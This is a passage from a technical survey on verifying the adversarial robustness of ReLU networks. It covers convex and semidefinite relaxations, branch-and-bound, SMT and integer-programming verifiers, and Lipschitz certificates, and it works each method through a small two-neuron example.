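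where the sum runs over the inputs in I. To prove the inequality, it is enough to check it at the corners of the input box, because ReLU is convex and the right-hand side is linear. Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, the inequalities for all such pairs I and h describe the convex hull of the neuron's graph over the box.

For the first neuron of the running example, ℓ({1}) = ℓ({2}) = 0 and ℓ({1, 2}) = −2ε, which gives y₁ ≤ x₁ + ε and y₁ ≤ x₂ + ε. The average of these two inequalities is the upper line of the triangle, so together they are tighter than it. For the second neuron, the inequalities are y₂ ≤ x₁ + ε and y₂ ≤ ε − x₂. Adding y₁ ≤ x₂ + ε and y₂ ≤ ε − x₂ gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2ε, so this relaxation is exact here too, although no single constraint contains both y₁ and y₂.

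The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A neuron that adds up 20 inputs, each between −1 and 1, has 184,756 different ones. A verifier does not need to list them all. It can solve the linear program with the inequalities it has, find the missing inequality that the current solution violates most, add it and solve again. To find that inequality, the verifier sorts the inputs by their position between lᵢ and uᵢ and adds them to I in that order, starting with the lowest, until it reaches the input h that would make ℓ(I) negative.

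Tjandraatmadja and colleagues report that even their fast propagation-based verifier, which avoids solving the full linear program, gave better results than the best possible algorithm subject to the barrier on networks from ERAN, a public collection of verification problems. The method still treats the inputs to each neuron as independent within their ranges, so it can miss dependencies between them in deeper layers.

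### Semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan and colleagues (2018) describe each ReLU with a quadratic equation. The output y equals ReLU(z) exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0,

since the equation forces y to be either 0 or z. The ℓ∞ ball becomes xᵢ² ≤ ε² for every input, taking the centre as the origin.

These constraints contain products of variables. The relaxation replaces each product with a new unknown and arranges the unknowns in a matrix, with one row and one column each for the constant 1, every input and every neuron. If every unknown equalled the product it replaces, the matrix would have rank one. The relaxation only requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, meaning that when the square of any linear combination of the variables is expanded and the unknowns are substituted for the products, the result is at least 0. Minimising g then becomes a semidefinite program,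 a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

The bound for the two-neuron network can be worked out by hand. The equation y² = yz implies (2y − z)² = z². Adding this up over both neurons gives

(2y₁ − z₁)² + (2y₂ − z₂)² = z₁² + z₂² = 2x₁² + 2x₂² ≤ 4ε².

If the squares of two numbers add up to at most 4ε², the numbers themselves add up to at most 2√2·ε. So y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + √2·ε ≤ (1 + √2)ε, and g ≥ 1 − 2.41ε. These steps also hold in the relaxation, and a feasible matrix attains the bound. In effect, the semidefinite program replaces the diamond with the disc around it, which is smaller than the square.

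| Relaxation | Lower bound on g | Certifies radii below | Bound at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 1 − 3ε | 0.333 | −0.2 |
| Semidefinite | 1 − 2.41ε | 0.414 | 0.03 |
| Both neurons jointly | 1 − 2ε | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Each neuron with all its inputs | 1 − 2ε | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Semidefinite relaxation suits the ℓ2 ball better. For this ball, z₁² + z₂² is at most 2ε², and the same argument gives the exact bound 1 − 2ε, while triangles give 1 − 2.41ε. The advantage grows with the number of neurons. Suppose 100 neurons each receive one coordinate of an input in the ℓ2 ball of radius ε around the origin. Their outputs sum to at most 10ε. The semidefinite program proves this bound, while the triangles give only 55ε.

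Neither relaxation is always tighter. Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron. For example, if z ranges from −4 to 1, the triangle limits y to at most 0.8 at z = 0, while the quadratic constraints alone allow y = 1. A verifier can use both by adding the triangle's inequalities to the semidefinite program.

The main disadvantage of the semidefinite relaxation is the size of its matrix. An MNIST network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons needs 985 rows, or almost a million entries, and a network with 10,000 neurons needs more than 100 million entries. Standard solvers repeatedly factorise the matrix, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of rows. Dathathri and colleagues (2020) avoided storing the matrix by applying a gradient-based method to the dual problem. SDP-CROWN (2025) instead derives linear bounds from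 a semidefinite relaxation for the ℓ2 ball and uses them in ordinary bound propagation.

### Networks that defeat every layer-by-layer relaxation

The strongest layer-by-layer relaxation would put all the neurons of a layer into one group and compute the convex hull exactly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that even this relaxation is incomplete. Their proof needs only one input, x, between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x), and with suitable constants the rest of the network computes the margin

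g = 2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − 1/2| − 1/2,

using two ReLUs for each absolute value.

As x increases from −1 to 1, the point (u₁, u₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then in another to (2, 1). The margin is at least 1/2 along the path, so the network is robust. However, any convex set that contains the path also contains (1, 1/2), the midpoint of its endpoints, where g is −1/2. Constraints on later layers cannot exclude this point, because they connect only neighbouring layers and, to be sound, must hold for every value of (u₁, u₂) that the earlier constraints allow. The relaxation therefore cannot certify the network, and multiplying the margin by a large constant can make the error arbitrarily large.

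Constraints that span several layers would solve this particular problem, because they could connect x, u₁, u₂ and g directly. Mao and colleagues prevent this by separating the two halves of the network with layers that only copy their inputs. If the constraints may span 90 percent of the layers, a 60-layer network with 55 copying layers is enough, counting linear steps and ReLUs as separate layers. The same argument works for any fixed share below 100 percent. A relaxation that spans all the layers is exact, but computing it is as hard as the original problem.

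These results do not depend on assuming P ≠ NP. The hardness results of Froese and colleagues allow for an accurate relaxation that takes exponential time, but Mao and colleagues rule out accurate relaxations that span only part of the network, even if they take exponential time.

### Functions that no network makes easy to analyse

A relaxation may fail on a network simply because of how the network computes its function. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always zero, but on the interval from −1 to 1, relaxing each ReLU separately with a triangle gives bounds of −1/2 and 1/2. Relaxing them jointly gives exactly 0. A network whose weights are all zero computes the same function, and even interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for it.

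Mirman and colleagues (2022) proved the stronger claim that, for at least one piecewise-linear function, interval analysis is not exact on any network that computes it. According to Mao and colleagues, however, earlier work had shown that for any piecewise-linear function and any chosen error, some network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that error of the true ones.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, extended the question to tighter relaxations. For functions of one input, every convex piecewise-linear function has a ReLU network that the triangle relaxation can analyse exactly. Multi-neuron relaxations achieve this for every piecewise-linear function of one input, convex or not, using networks with only one hidden layer. With two inputs, the triangle relaxation cannot exactly analyse any ReLU network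 that computes max(x₁, x₂).

The usual network for max(x₁, x₂) computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the unit square, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the output, while the true maximum is 1. k-ReLU gives the same bound for every k because the network has only one unstable neuron to group. Bounding that neuron's output y in terms of both inputs gives y ≤ 1 − x₂, so the network's output, x₂ + y, is at most 1. Mao and colleagues extend this to the maximum of any number of inputs.

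The literature uses "single-neuron" in two ways. Mao and colleagues call this relaxation multi-neuron because it involves all the layer's inputs, whereas *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* describes a similar one as a tightened single-neuron relaxation. The impossibility result for max(x₁, x₂) applies only to relaxations based solely on each neuron's own pre-activation.

Mao and colleagues also prove that, for every piecewise-linear function and every input polytope, some network computes the function on that polytope and can be analyzed exactly with the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation. To construct it, they take any network for the function and clip its output to the range between the function's true minimum and maximum on the polytope. They acknowledge that this is impractical, because it requires knowing in advance the bounds that the analysis is meant to find.

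For a single fixed input set, even interval bounds can be exact on a suitably rewritten network, so the result is also weaker evidence for the advantage of multi-neuron relaxations than it seems. At ε = 0.4, the two-neuron network's margin g has a minimum of 0.2. On this ball, g equals 0.2 + ReLU(g − 0.2), and interval bounds on the second form give exactly 0.2. But proving that the two forms agree on the ball means proving g ≥ 0.2, which is the original problem. The impossibility results for intervals and triangles can therefore hold only when a single network must allow exact analysis on every input box. The network for max(x₁, x₂) meets this stricter requirement when each ReLU is constrained through all its inputs, so it is better evidence that the tighter relaxations can do more.

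Splitting the input set can make any of these relaxations exact, and a tighter one may need fewer pieces. Mao and colleagues compare the worst cases for computing the maximum of d inputs. A verifier that relaxes each neuron separately and splits until every neuron is stable ends up with 2^(d−1) pieces, or 524,288 for 20 inputs, whereas the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation needs no splits. These counts are for finding the exact maximum. A verifier that only has to prove that the maximum stays below a threshold can stop splitting once its upper bounds are below that threshold.

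## Exact verification: SMT, integer programming, and branch and bound

Fixing the states of all k unstable neurons makes the network linear, but there can be up to 2ᵏ cases to check. Complete verifiers avoid checking most of them individually by fixing a few neurons at a time and computing a lower bound on the margin g after each step. If the bound is positive with only j neurons fixed, the verifier can rule out counterexamples in up to 2^(k−j) activation patterns at once.

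### Three cases for the two-neuron network

At ε = 0.4, the triangle relaxation shows only that the two-neuron network's margin is at least −0.2. A verifier can then treat the inputs where neuron 1 is inactive (z₁ ≤ 0) separately from those where it is active (z₁ ≥ 0).

| Case | Linear lower bound on g | Minimum | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ball | 0.2 − x₁ | −0.2 | split neuron 1 |
| Neuron 1 inactive | 0.6 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.2 | close |
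| Neuron 1 active | 0.6 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.2 | split neuron 2 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 | close |
| Both neurons active | 1 − 2x₁ | 0.2 | close |

The three closed cases prove robustness. When neuron 1 is inactive, the bound is positive even though neuron 2 is still unstable, so this case covers two of the four activation patterns. The reduction is small here, but in a network with 50 unstable neurons, a case that closes after ten splits covers up to 2⁴⁰ patterns.

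The same splits certify robustness for every radius ε with 1/3 ≤ ε < 1/2. At ε = 0.6, where the network is not robust, they yield a counterexample. With neuron 1 inactive, the bound on the margin is −0.2, attained at (0.6, −0.6), where the true margin is also −0.2.

### The branch-and-bound loop

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes verifiers with different origins as versions of branch and bound. They differ mainly in how they bound a case and how they choose the next split. The general loop for one rival class is:

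```
search the ball with an attack
if the attack finds an input with g ≤ 0: return "not robust"
open cases = [the whole ball, with no neuron fixed]
while there are open cases:
    take one open case and compute a lower bound on g
    if the bound is positive or the case is empty: close the case
    else if the real network has g ≤ 0 at the minimising input:
        return "not robust"
    else: choose an unstable neuron or an input coordinate
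          and replace the case with its two halves
return "robust"
```

If the verifier splits only neurons, the loop always ends. Once a case has no unstable neurons left, the network is linear on that case, so the verifier can compute the exact minimum with a linear program and either close the case or find a counterexample. With k unstable neurons, the verifier computes at most 2^(k+1) − 1 bounds. In the example, the limit is seven bounds, and the verifier needed five.

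For a robust network, the verifier has to close every case, so the order makes little difference. If a counterexample exists, a good order finds it sooner, and a natural choice is to take the case with the lowest bound first. If time runs out, the lowest bound among the open cases is still a lower bound on g.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers handle formulas that combine true/false variables with constraints on numbers. A SAT solver assigns the true/false values, and a theory solver checks whether the resulting numerical constraints can all hold at once. To verify robustness, an SMT solver searches the ball for an input with g ≤ 0. If it proves that none exists, the network is robust on that ball.

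Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to delay the true/false choices as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, which keeps a value for every variable and changes them step by step until all linear equations and bounds hold. Reluplex stores each neuron's pre-activation z and output y as separate variables and initially ignores the requirement that y = ReLU(z). Whenever a pair violates this requirement, Reluplex changes z or y to repair it, then repairs any linear constraint the change has broken.

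On the two-neuron network with ε = 0.6, the search for an input with g ≤ 0 could proceed like this, starting with every variable at 0:

1. The condition g ≤ 0 requires y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1, so set y₁ to 1.
2. Now y₁ = 1 but z₁ = 0, so set z₁ to 1.
3. Since z₁ = x₁ + x₂, set x₁ to 0.6 and x₂ to 0.4.
4. This makes z₂ = x₁ − x₂ = 0.2, so set y₂ to 0.2.

All constraints now hold, and (0.6, 0.4) is an adversarial input with margin −0.2. Reluplex did not have to split a single neuron.

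At ε = 0.4 no such input exists, and the repairs could go on forever. Reluplex therefore splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases after five repairs, a number that Katz and colleagues found by experiment. It also uses the linear equations to tighten the range of each variable, which often shows that other neurons must be active or inactive. In their tests, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine whether each of the rest was active or inactive.

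If the ranges contradict each other, Reluplex traces the contradiction to the split that caused it. For example, if the fifth of eight nested splits already made the case impossible, Reluplex undoes splits eight, seven and six at once without trying their alternatives.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple problems involving two aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Each problem was to find an input that gives an output above some value, and such an input always existed. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Within the four-hour limit, Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, solved three, and the best SMT solvers solved two. Gurobi was fast on the problems it could solve without case splits and timed out on the others.

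Proving that no such input exists took much longer. For one property, Reluplex completed proofs on 41 networks and timed out on four more. The completed proofs took an average of 2.7 hours and about 37,000 splits each, far fewer splits than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive states for 300 neurons.

A small ball helps because it fixes many neurons from the start. In their paper on robustness, Katz and colleagues report that Reluplex could check local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but could compare every pair of nearby inputs in a larger region only for networks with a few dozen neurons. Even at a fixed radius, running times varied widely with the input. For one network, proving that no score changes by 0.03 or more took between 400 and 38,161 seconds.

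#### Marabou

Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex, but *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a different default search. For each case, a procedure called DeepSoI adds up how far the current values violate the ReLU equations. It then searches the convex relaxation, partly at random, for values that bring this total to zero. If it has to split, it chooses the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total.

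Marabou also runs linear bound propagation in every new case and uses the tighter ranges in the search. It can instead pass the whole problem to Gurobi, which works better than Marabou's own search on some problems but not others.

### Learning from failed cases

A SAT solver can record why a case failed. Suppose a verifier has fixed the states of 20 neurons and proves that no adversarial input is possible, but the proof uses only three of those states. The verifier can then store a conflict clause, a rule that forbids this combination of three states. The clause rules out an eighth of all 2ᵏ combinations, including many that differ from the current case in the other 17 neurons. Without it, the verifier might derive the same conflict thousands of times.

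Planet, a tool presented in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017), combines this kind of learning with the triangle relaxation. A SAT solver chooses the state of one neuron at a time. After each choice, Planet propagates the resulting ranges through the network to find other neurons whose states are now determined. Propagation is much faster than solving a linear program, so Planet solves the linear program over the triangles only when propagation finds nothing new, to see whether an adversarial input is still possible.

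If the linear program has no solution, Planet uses elastic filtering to look for a small set of chosen states that makes it infeasible. It allows the chosen states to be violated and minimises the total violation. It then makes the most violated state mandatory and solves the program again, repeating until the mandatory states alone make the program infeasible. Those states form the conflict clause.

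Ehlers tested Planet on 500 questions about a network that predicts vehicle collisions. Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices were too slow on the plain problems. After Ehlers added Planet's triangle constraints, Yices became practical and Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases. Much of Planet's advantage came from this relaxation, although Gurobi is also better optimised than the open-source linear solver Planet uses.

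An MNIST experiment shows how abruptly the difficulty can increase with the radius. Planet took 107 seconds to prove that the network would not classify an image of a 3 as a 4 if pixels away from the edges changed by up to 8% of the brightness range. When the limit was 12%, Planet found no answer in four hours.

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) introduces NeuralSAT, which replaces most of the linear programs with linear bound propagation. NeuralSAT sometimes restarts the search but keeps the clauses it has learned, so it can try a better order of splits without losing earlier results. On one difficult set of problems, learning and restarts increased the number it solved by 53%. Planet, as Ehlers describes it, also learns clauses, although Duong and colleagues argue that both Reluplex and Planet gave up the benefits of clause learning.

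On the two-neuron network at ε = 0.4, NeuralSAT could first set neuron 1 to inactive, find that the margin is positive throughout, and learn the clause "neuron 1 is active". With neuron 1 active, it would then find that both states of neuron 2 also give a positive margin. No combination of states remains, so the network is robust.

Shorter clauses rule out more combinations. *PICID* (2025) obtains them by working backwards through the proof that a case is impossible and keeping only the choices the proof depends on. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses clauses when a later question is a restricted version of an earlier one. For example, a combination that cannot produce an adversarial input at radius 0.4 cannot produce one at 0.3, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. A clause learned at 0.3 may not hold at 0.4, so a binary search for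 the boundary distance can carry clauses over only to smaller radii.

### Integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. If its pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then four inequalities describe y = ReLU(z) exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

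When a = 0, the third inequality forces y to be 0. When a = 1, the fourth forces y to equal z. Stable neurons need no such variable, and all other parts of the network are already linear. Minimising g over the ball subject to these constraints gives the exact lowest margin. Adding the constraint g ≤ 0 and minimising the distance from x₀ instead gives the boundary distance under the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm.

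Allowing a to take any value between 0 and 1 turns this into an ordinary linear program. The third inequality then requires a ≥ y/u, and the fourth requires a ≤ 1 − (y − z)/|l|. A suitable a exists if and only if the lower limit does not exceed the upper one, which rearranges to

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, this is the triangle relaxation. Integer-programming solvers start from this relaxation and then branch on variables with fractional values. At ε = 0.4, the relaxed optimum for the two-neuron network is at (0.4, 0) with a₁ = a₂ = 3/4. Setting a₁ to 0 and then to 1 gives the same split as before.

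The encoding works best with narrow ranges, which make the triangles smaller and leave fewer neurons that need a whole-number variable. Tjeng and colleagues first computed these ranges with interval arithmetic, then solved linear programs only for neurons whose state was still undetermined. In 2017 they reported that their verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than earlier exact verifiers. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN still uses integer programming on smaller networks, with ranges from α-CROWN.

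### Searching outward from the input

GeoCert, a 2019 method by Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, finds the boundary distance without fixing a radius in advance. It starts in the linear region that contains the input. It computes the distance from the input to each edge of the region and to any part of the decision boundary inside it, and puts these distances in a sorted queue. It then takes the nearest item. If that is a region edge, GeoCert enters the region on the other side and adds that region's edges and any decision boundary inside it to the queue. If it is part of the decision boundary, its distance is the answer.

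Both neurons of the two-neuron network are active at the input (0.3, 0.2). In the ℓ∞ norm, neuron 2 switches off at distance 0.05, the decision boundary x₁ = 1/2 is at distance 0.2, and neuron 1 switches off at distance 0.25. GeoCert therefore first enters the region where only neuron 1 is active. Within that region, the decision boundary and the other edge are both at distance 0.3. The nearest item left in the queue is the decision boundary at distance 0.2, so the search ends without opening the other two regions.

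GeoCert's answer is correct because a straight line from the input to the nearest point on the decision boundary crosses only region edges that are closer to the input than that point. GeoCert opens all the regions along this line before it can accept anything farther away. If it stops early, the smallest distance in the queue is a certified radius.

GeoCert must examine every region it reaches before the decision boundary, and there can be exponentially many. Branch and bound can skip large groups of regions because a single relaxation covers each group.

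### Split constraints without a linear program

Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for each case, which is slow and difficult to run on a GPU. Linear bound propagation is much faster, but ordinary CROWN does not make full use of a split. It treats the split neuron as linear but still minimises the margin over the whole ball, including inputs outside the case.

The one-input network from the discussion of α-CROWN shows the problem. Its margin is 0.2 + ReLU(x) − x/2 for x between −1 and 3, with a minimum of 0.2. When the neuron is inactive, the margin is 0.2 − x/2. Minimising this over the whole interval gives −1.3 at x = 3, but x cannot be positive when the neuron is inactive.

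β-CROWN, introduced by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, adds the missing condition through a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the inactive case x is at most 0, so adding βx can only lower the margin, and the result

0.2 − x/2 + βx = 0.2 + (β − 1/2)x

is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1/2 it is 0.2 everywhere. In the active case the margin is 0.2 + x/2, and β-CROWN subtracts βx instead. This raises the bound from −0.3 to 0.2, again with β = 1/2.

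In this example, a verifier could shorten the interval for x. But a pre-activation usually depends on many input coordinates, and the inputs that give it a particular sign do not form a box. β-CROWN therefore adds the term for each split neuron during back-substitution and adjusts the multipliers β and the lower slopes α together by gradient ascent. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the ascent can stop after a few steps.

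Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed ranges of the hidden neurons, the best choice of α and β gives the same bound as the linear program with the split constraints. β-CROWN can also optimise those ranges, and may then give a tighter bound than the linear program.

The multipliers also reveal empty cases. For instance, both neurons of the running example are unstable on the ball of radius 0.2 around (0.3, 0). They cannot both be inactive, because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≥ 0.2. Giving both neurons the multiplier β adds at least 0.2β to the bound, so the bound grows without limit as β increases. CROWN alone cannot detect such contradictions, so branch and bound with CROWN must occasionally solve a linear program to be complete.

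#### Many cases at once

This method suits GPUs because the cases use the same weights and matrix multiplications, with different ranges, slopes and multipliers, so a GPU can bound many cases in one batch. Wang and colleagues tested the gain on 100 robustness problems for a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each.

| Method for bounding cases | Branching rule | Average time | Average number of branches | Timeouts |
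|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Bound propagation without split constraints | BaBSR | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

With the same branching rule, the linear-programming verifier handled one branch every 2.3 seconds, while β-CROWN handled more than 2,000 per second. β-CROWN explored far more branches but still finished sooner. The comparison is inexact because the other verifiers' results came from their own authors and some of those verifiers ran on CPUs.

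Fast splitting can also certify more images than a tighter relaxation. On one small convolutional network for MNIST, CROWN certified 15.8% of the test images and PRIMA, which relaxes several neurons together, certified 59.8%. β-CROWN with branch and bound certified 72.7%, close to the 73.2% upper bound set by an attack. It averaged 7 seconds per image, while PRIMA averaged 42. On another MNIST network, a semidefinite method certified 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN certified 70.5% and took 21 seconds per image.

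On some networks, a large gap remains between the share of images certified as robust and the upper bound from attacks. For a fully connected MNIST network with eight layers of 100 neurons, β-CROWN certified 62.0% of the images, while the attack showed that at most 82.0% were robust.

### Choosing the neuron to split

A split that barely improves the bound in either half still doubles the work. If the two-neuron network's margin also contained the term −0.01·ReLU(z₃), and z₃ had the same range as z₁ and z₂, splitting neuron 3 could raise the first bound by at most 0.004.

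BaBSR, the rule in the first three rows of the table, quickly estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) takes BaBSR's top few candidates, computes the bounds after splitting each one, and picks the best. This adds some computation per split, but in the experiment above it cut the number of branches by more than half. Other researchers trained a graph neural network to make the choice. A bad prediction slows verification but cannot produce a false proof, because the verifier still has to bound both halves.

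The network built from eight 3-SAT clauses has 32 unstable neurons, but well-chosen splits leave only eight cases to check. All eight literal units for the variable X₁ switch at x₁ = 1/2, so splitting one of them fixes the other seven. Doing the same for X₂ and X₃ gives eight cases in which only overflow units can still be unstable. These units have positive coefficients in the margin, so the margin is convex within each case and one linear program finds its exact minimum. Solving these eight programs proves that the network is robust. Splitting an overflow unit first, by contrast, may fix no other neuron. With n variables, splitting on the literal units still gives 2ⁿ cases, so good branching does not avoid the exponential growth expected of an NP-hard problem.

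### Cuts

A cut is an additional inequality that removes part of the relaxation without removing any possible adversarial input. The joint constraint from the previous section,

y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + ε,

is a cut for the two-neuron network. At ε = 0.4 it raises the first bound from −0.2 to 0.2, so the verifier does not need to split at all.

GCP-CROWN (2022) lets bound propagation use cuts. β-CROWN has multipliers only for conditions on the sign of a single neuron, while GCP-CROWN can attach a multiplier to any linear inequality over the pre-activations, the outputs and the on/off variables of the integer program. Integer-programming solvers routinely generate such cuts and can supply them.

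BICCOS, the method of *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives cuts from cases that the verifier has already closed. Suppose the margin is positive whenever neuron 3 is inactive and neuron 7 is active. An adversarial input cannot have this combination, so the verifier can add

a₇ − a₃ ≤ 0,

which excludes a₃ = 0 and a₇ = 1 but allows the other three combinations.

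This inequality contains the same information as the conflict clause "neuron 3 is active or neuron 7 is inactive", but it can help earlier. The clause fixes neuron 7 only after the verifier has made neuron 3 inactive, and fixes neuron 3 only after it has made neuron 7 active. The inequality also restricts fractional values of a₃ and a₇, so it can improve bounds before either neuron has been split. Each cut makes the bound slower to compute, though, so adding every available cut may not save time.

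### Clipping the ball

A verifier can also discard the parts of the ball where the current bound is positive. For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.4, the first linear bound is g ≥ 0.2 − x₁, so an adversarial input would need x₁ ≥ 0.2. This leaves a box with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.4 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4.

In the smaller box, both pre-activations range from −0.2 to 0.8, and the upper line for each neuron is 0.8z + 0.16. Therefore

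g ≥ 1 − 0.8(z₁ + z₂) − 0.32 = 0.68 − 1.6x₁ ≥ 0.04,

which proves robustness without splitting a neuron.

Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added to its verifier in 2025, uses such linear bounds to remove parts of the domain and to tighten the ranges of hidden neurons. It works with neuron splits and input splits. The team reports in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the method reduced problem size and total running time by more than 50% when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a controlled system is stable. The gain on image classifiers may be different.

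### Splitting inputs instead of neurons

A verifier can also split the input ball, for example by halving the range of one coordinate. Each half is also a box, so even interval arithmetic can make full use of the split without multipliers. As the boxes shrink, the ranges of all neurons narrow and more neurons become stable.

On the two-neuron network at ε = 0.4, cutting the input box at x₁ = 0 proves the left half robust but leaves a bound of −0.07 on the right half. Cutting the right half again at x₁ = 0.2 gives positive bounds of 0.28 and 0.04 on its two parts. Three boxes are therefore enough, the same as the number of cases needed with neuron splits.

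Splitting inputs works best when there are few of them. The aircraft networks have five inputs, so dividing every input range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, few enough for a GPU to process in batches. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so halving every range once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, and halving the range of one pixel usually narrows the neurons' ranges very little. Splitting on a single neuron can restrict a combination of many pixels.

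When Marabou divides a problem among several processors, it splits inputs by default only if the network has at most ten inputs. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT similarly splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at the same time.

Input splitting can also perform poorly when the radius is very close to the distance to the decision boundary. If the lowest margin in the ball is barely positive, the bounds become positive only in very small boxes. If the lowest margin is exactly 0 and ties go to the predicted class, splitting may never end, because the bound can remain slightly negative in every box around the point where the scores tie. Neuron splitting with exact arithmetic still finishes in this case.

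## Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing

Complete verifiers have to work through the network's activation patterns. Another kind of certificate requires only the margin at the input and a bound on how fast that margin can fall as the input changes.

### Margin divided by slope

If L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin function g, or any upper bound on it, then

g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L‖δ‖.

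The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is below g(x₀)/L, so g(x₀)/L is a certified radius. A verifier computes L once for the whole network, after which certifying each new input takes one forward pass. With several competing classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii computed for them. A large margin does not establish robustness unless L is also known, because multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and L by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged.

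Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but the product of the layers' norms is an upper bound that is easy to compute. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs, and a ReLU never stretches a difference. In the two-neuron network, changing both inputs by 1 can change a pre-activation by 2, so the first layer's ℓ∞ norm is 2. The output layer adds two ReLU outputs, so its norm is also 2. The product is 4 and the margin at the origin is 1, which gives a certified radius of 1/4. The true constant is 2, which gives a radius of 1/2, the exact distance to the boundary.

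Interval bounds gave the same radius because they also ignore the link between the two pre-activations. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the product of layer norms can never certify a larger radius than interval bounds, because each layer widens an interval by at most a factor of its norm.

In the ℓ2 norm, however, the product is exact for this network. The first layer's matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), multiplies the length of every vector by √2, so the bound loses nothing there. The output layer's norm is also √2, so the product is 2.

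Even the exact Lipschitz constant can give a radius that is too small, because the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary only if the margin falls at the maximum rate all the way there. At the input (−1, 0) the margin is again 1, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is 1/2. But the nearest boundary points, (0, 1) and (0, −1), are at distance 1. On the way to either point, the margin stays constant for the first half and falls at the maximum rate only in the second.

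*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these methods by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), also gives a formula for when L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores rather than of a single margin. The radius is then the margin divided by L for ℓ1, by √2·L for ℓ2 and by 2L for ℓ∞. The extra factor allows for the predicted class's score falling while the rival's rises. In the two-neuron network the predicted class's score is constant, so the factor of 2 is unnecessary, and the formula gives an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/4 even with the exact constant.

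### Semidefinite estimates of the constant

LipSDP, a 2019 method by Fazlyab and colleagues, bounds the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the whole network at once. It uses the fact that when any ReLU's pre-activation changes, its output changes in the same direction and by no more than the pre-activation does.

The one-input network from the discussion of α-CROWN, with the margin 0.7 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1)/2, shows how this works. Its slopes are 0, −1/2 and 1/2, so its constant is 1/2. The layer norms are √2 and √1.25, and their product is 1.58. Suppose two inputs differ by h, the first ReLU's outputs by a, and the second's by b. The ReLU property says that a(h − a) and b(h − b) are never negative. Expanding the brackets confirms that

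h² − (a − b/2)² = 2a(h − a) + b(h − b) + (h − a − b/2)² + b²/2.

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the change in the margin, a − b/2, is at most h. The constant is therefore at most 1.

LipSDP searches for such a proof automatically. A semidefinite program chooses the multipliers of the ReLU terms, here 2 and 1, to minimize the bound on the Lipschitz constant. The bound cannot go below 1 in this example, because the ReLU property alone allows a = h and b = 0. No two inputs of the real network produce that combination, since the second ReLU is active whenever the first is.

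The semidefinite program's matrix grows with the number of inputs and neurons, as in the semidefinite relaxation of single robustness problems, but LipSDP solves the program only once per network. A better estimate of the Lipschitz constant has limited value if the true constant is large, and Brau and colleagues point out that ordinary training does nothing to keep it small.

### Networks with a constant of 1

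A designer can instead build the network so that its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is at most 1 whatever weights it learns. This requires every linear layer to have ℓ2 norm at most 1. A layer's ℓ2 norm is the largest singular value of its matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector.

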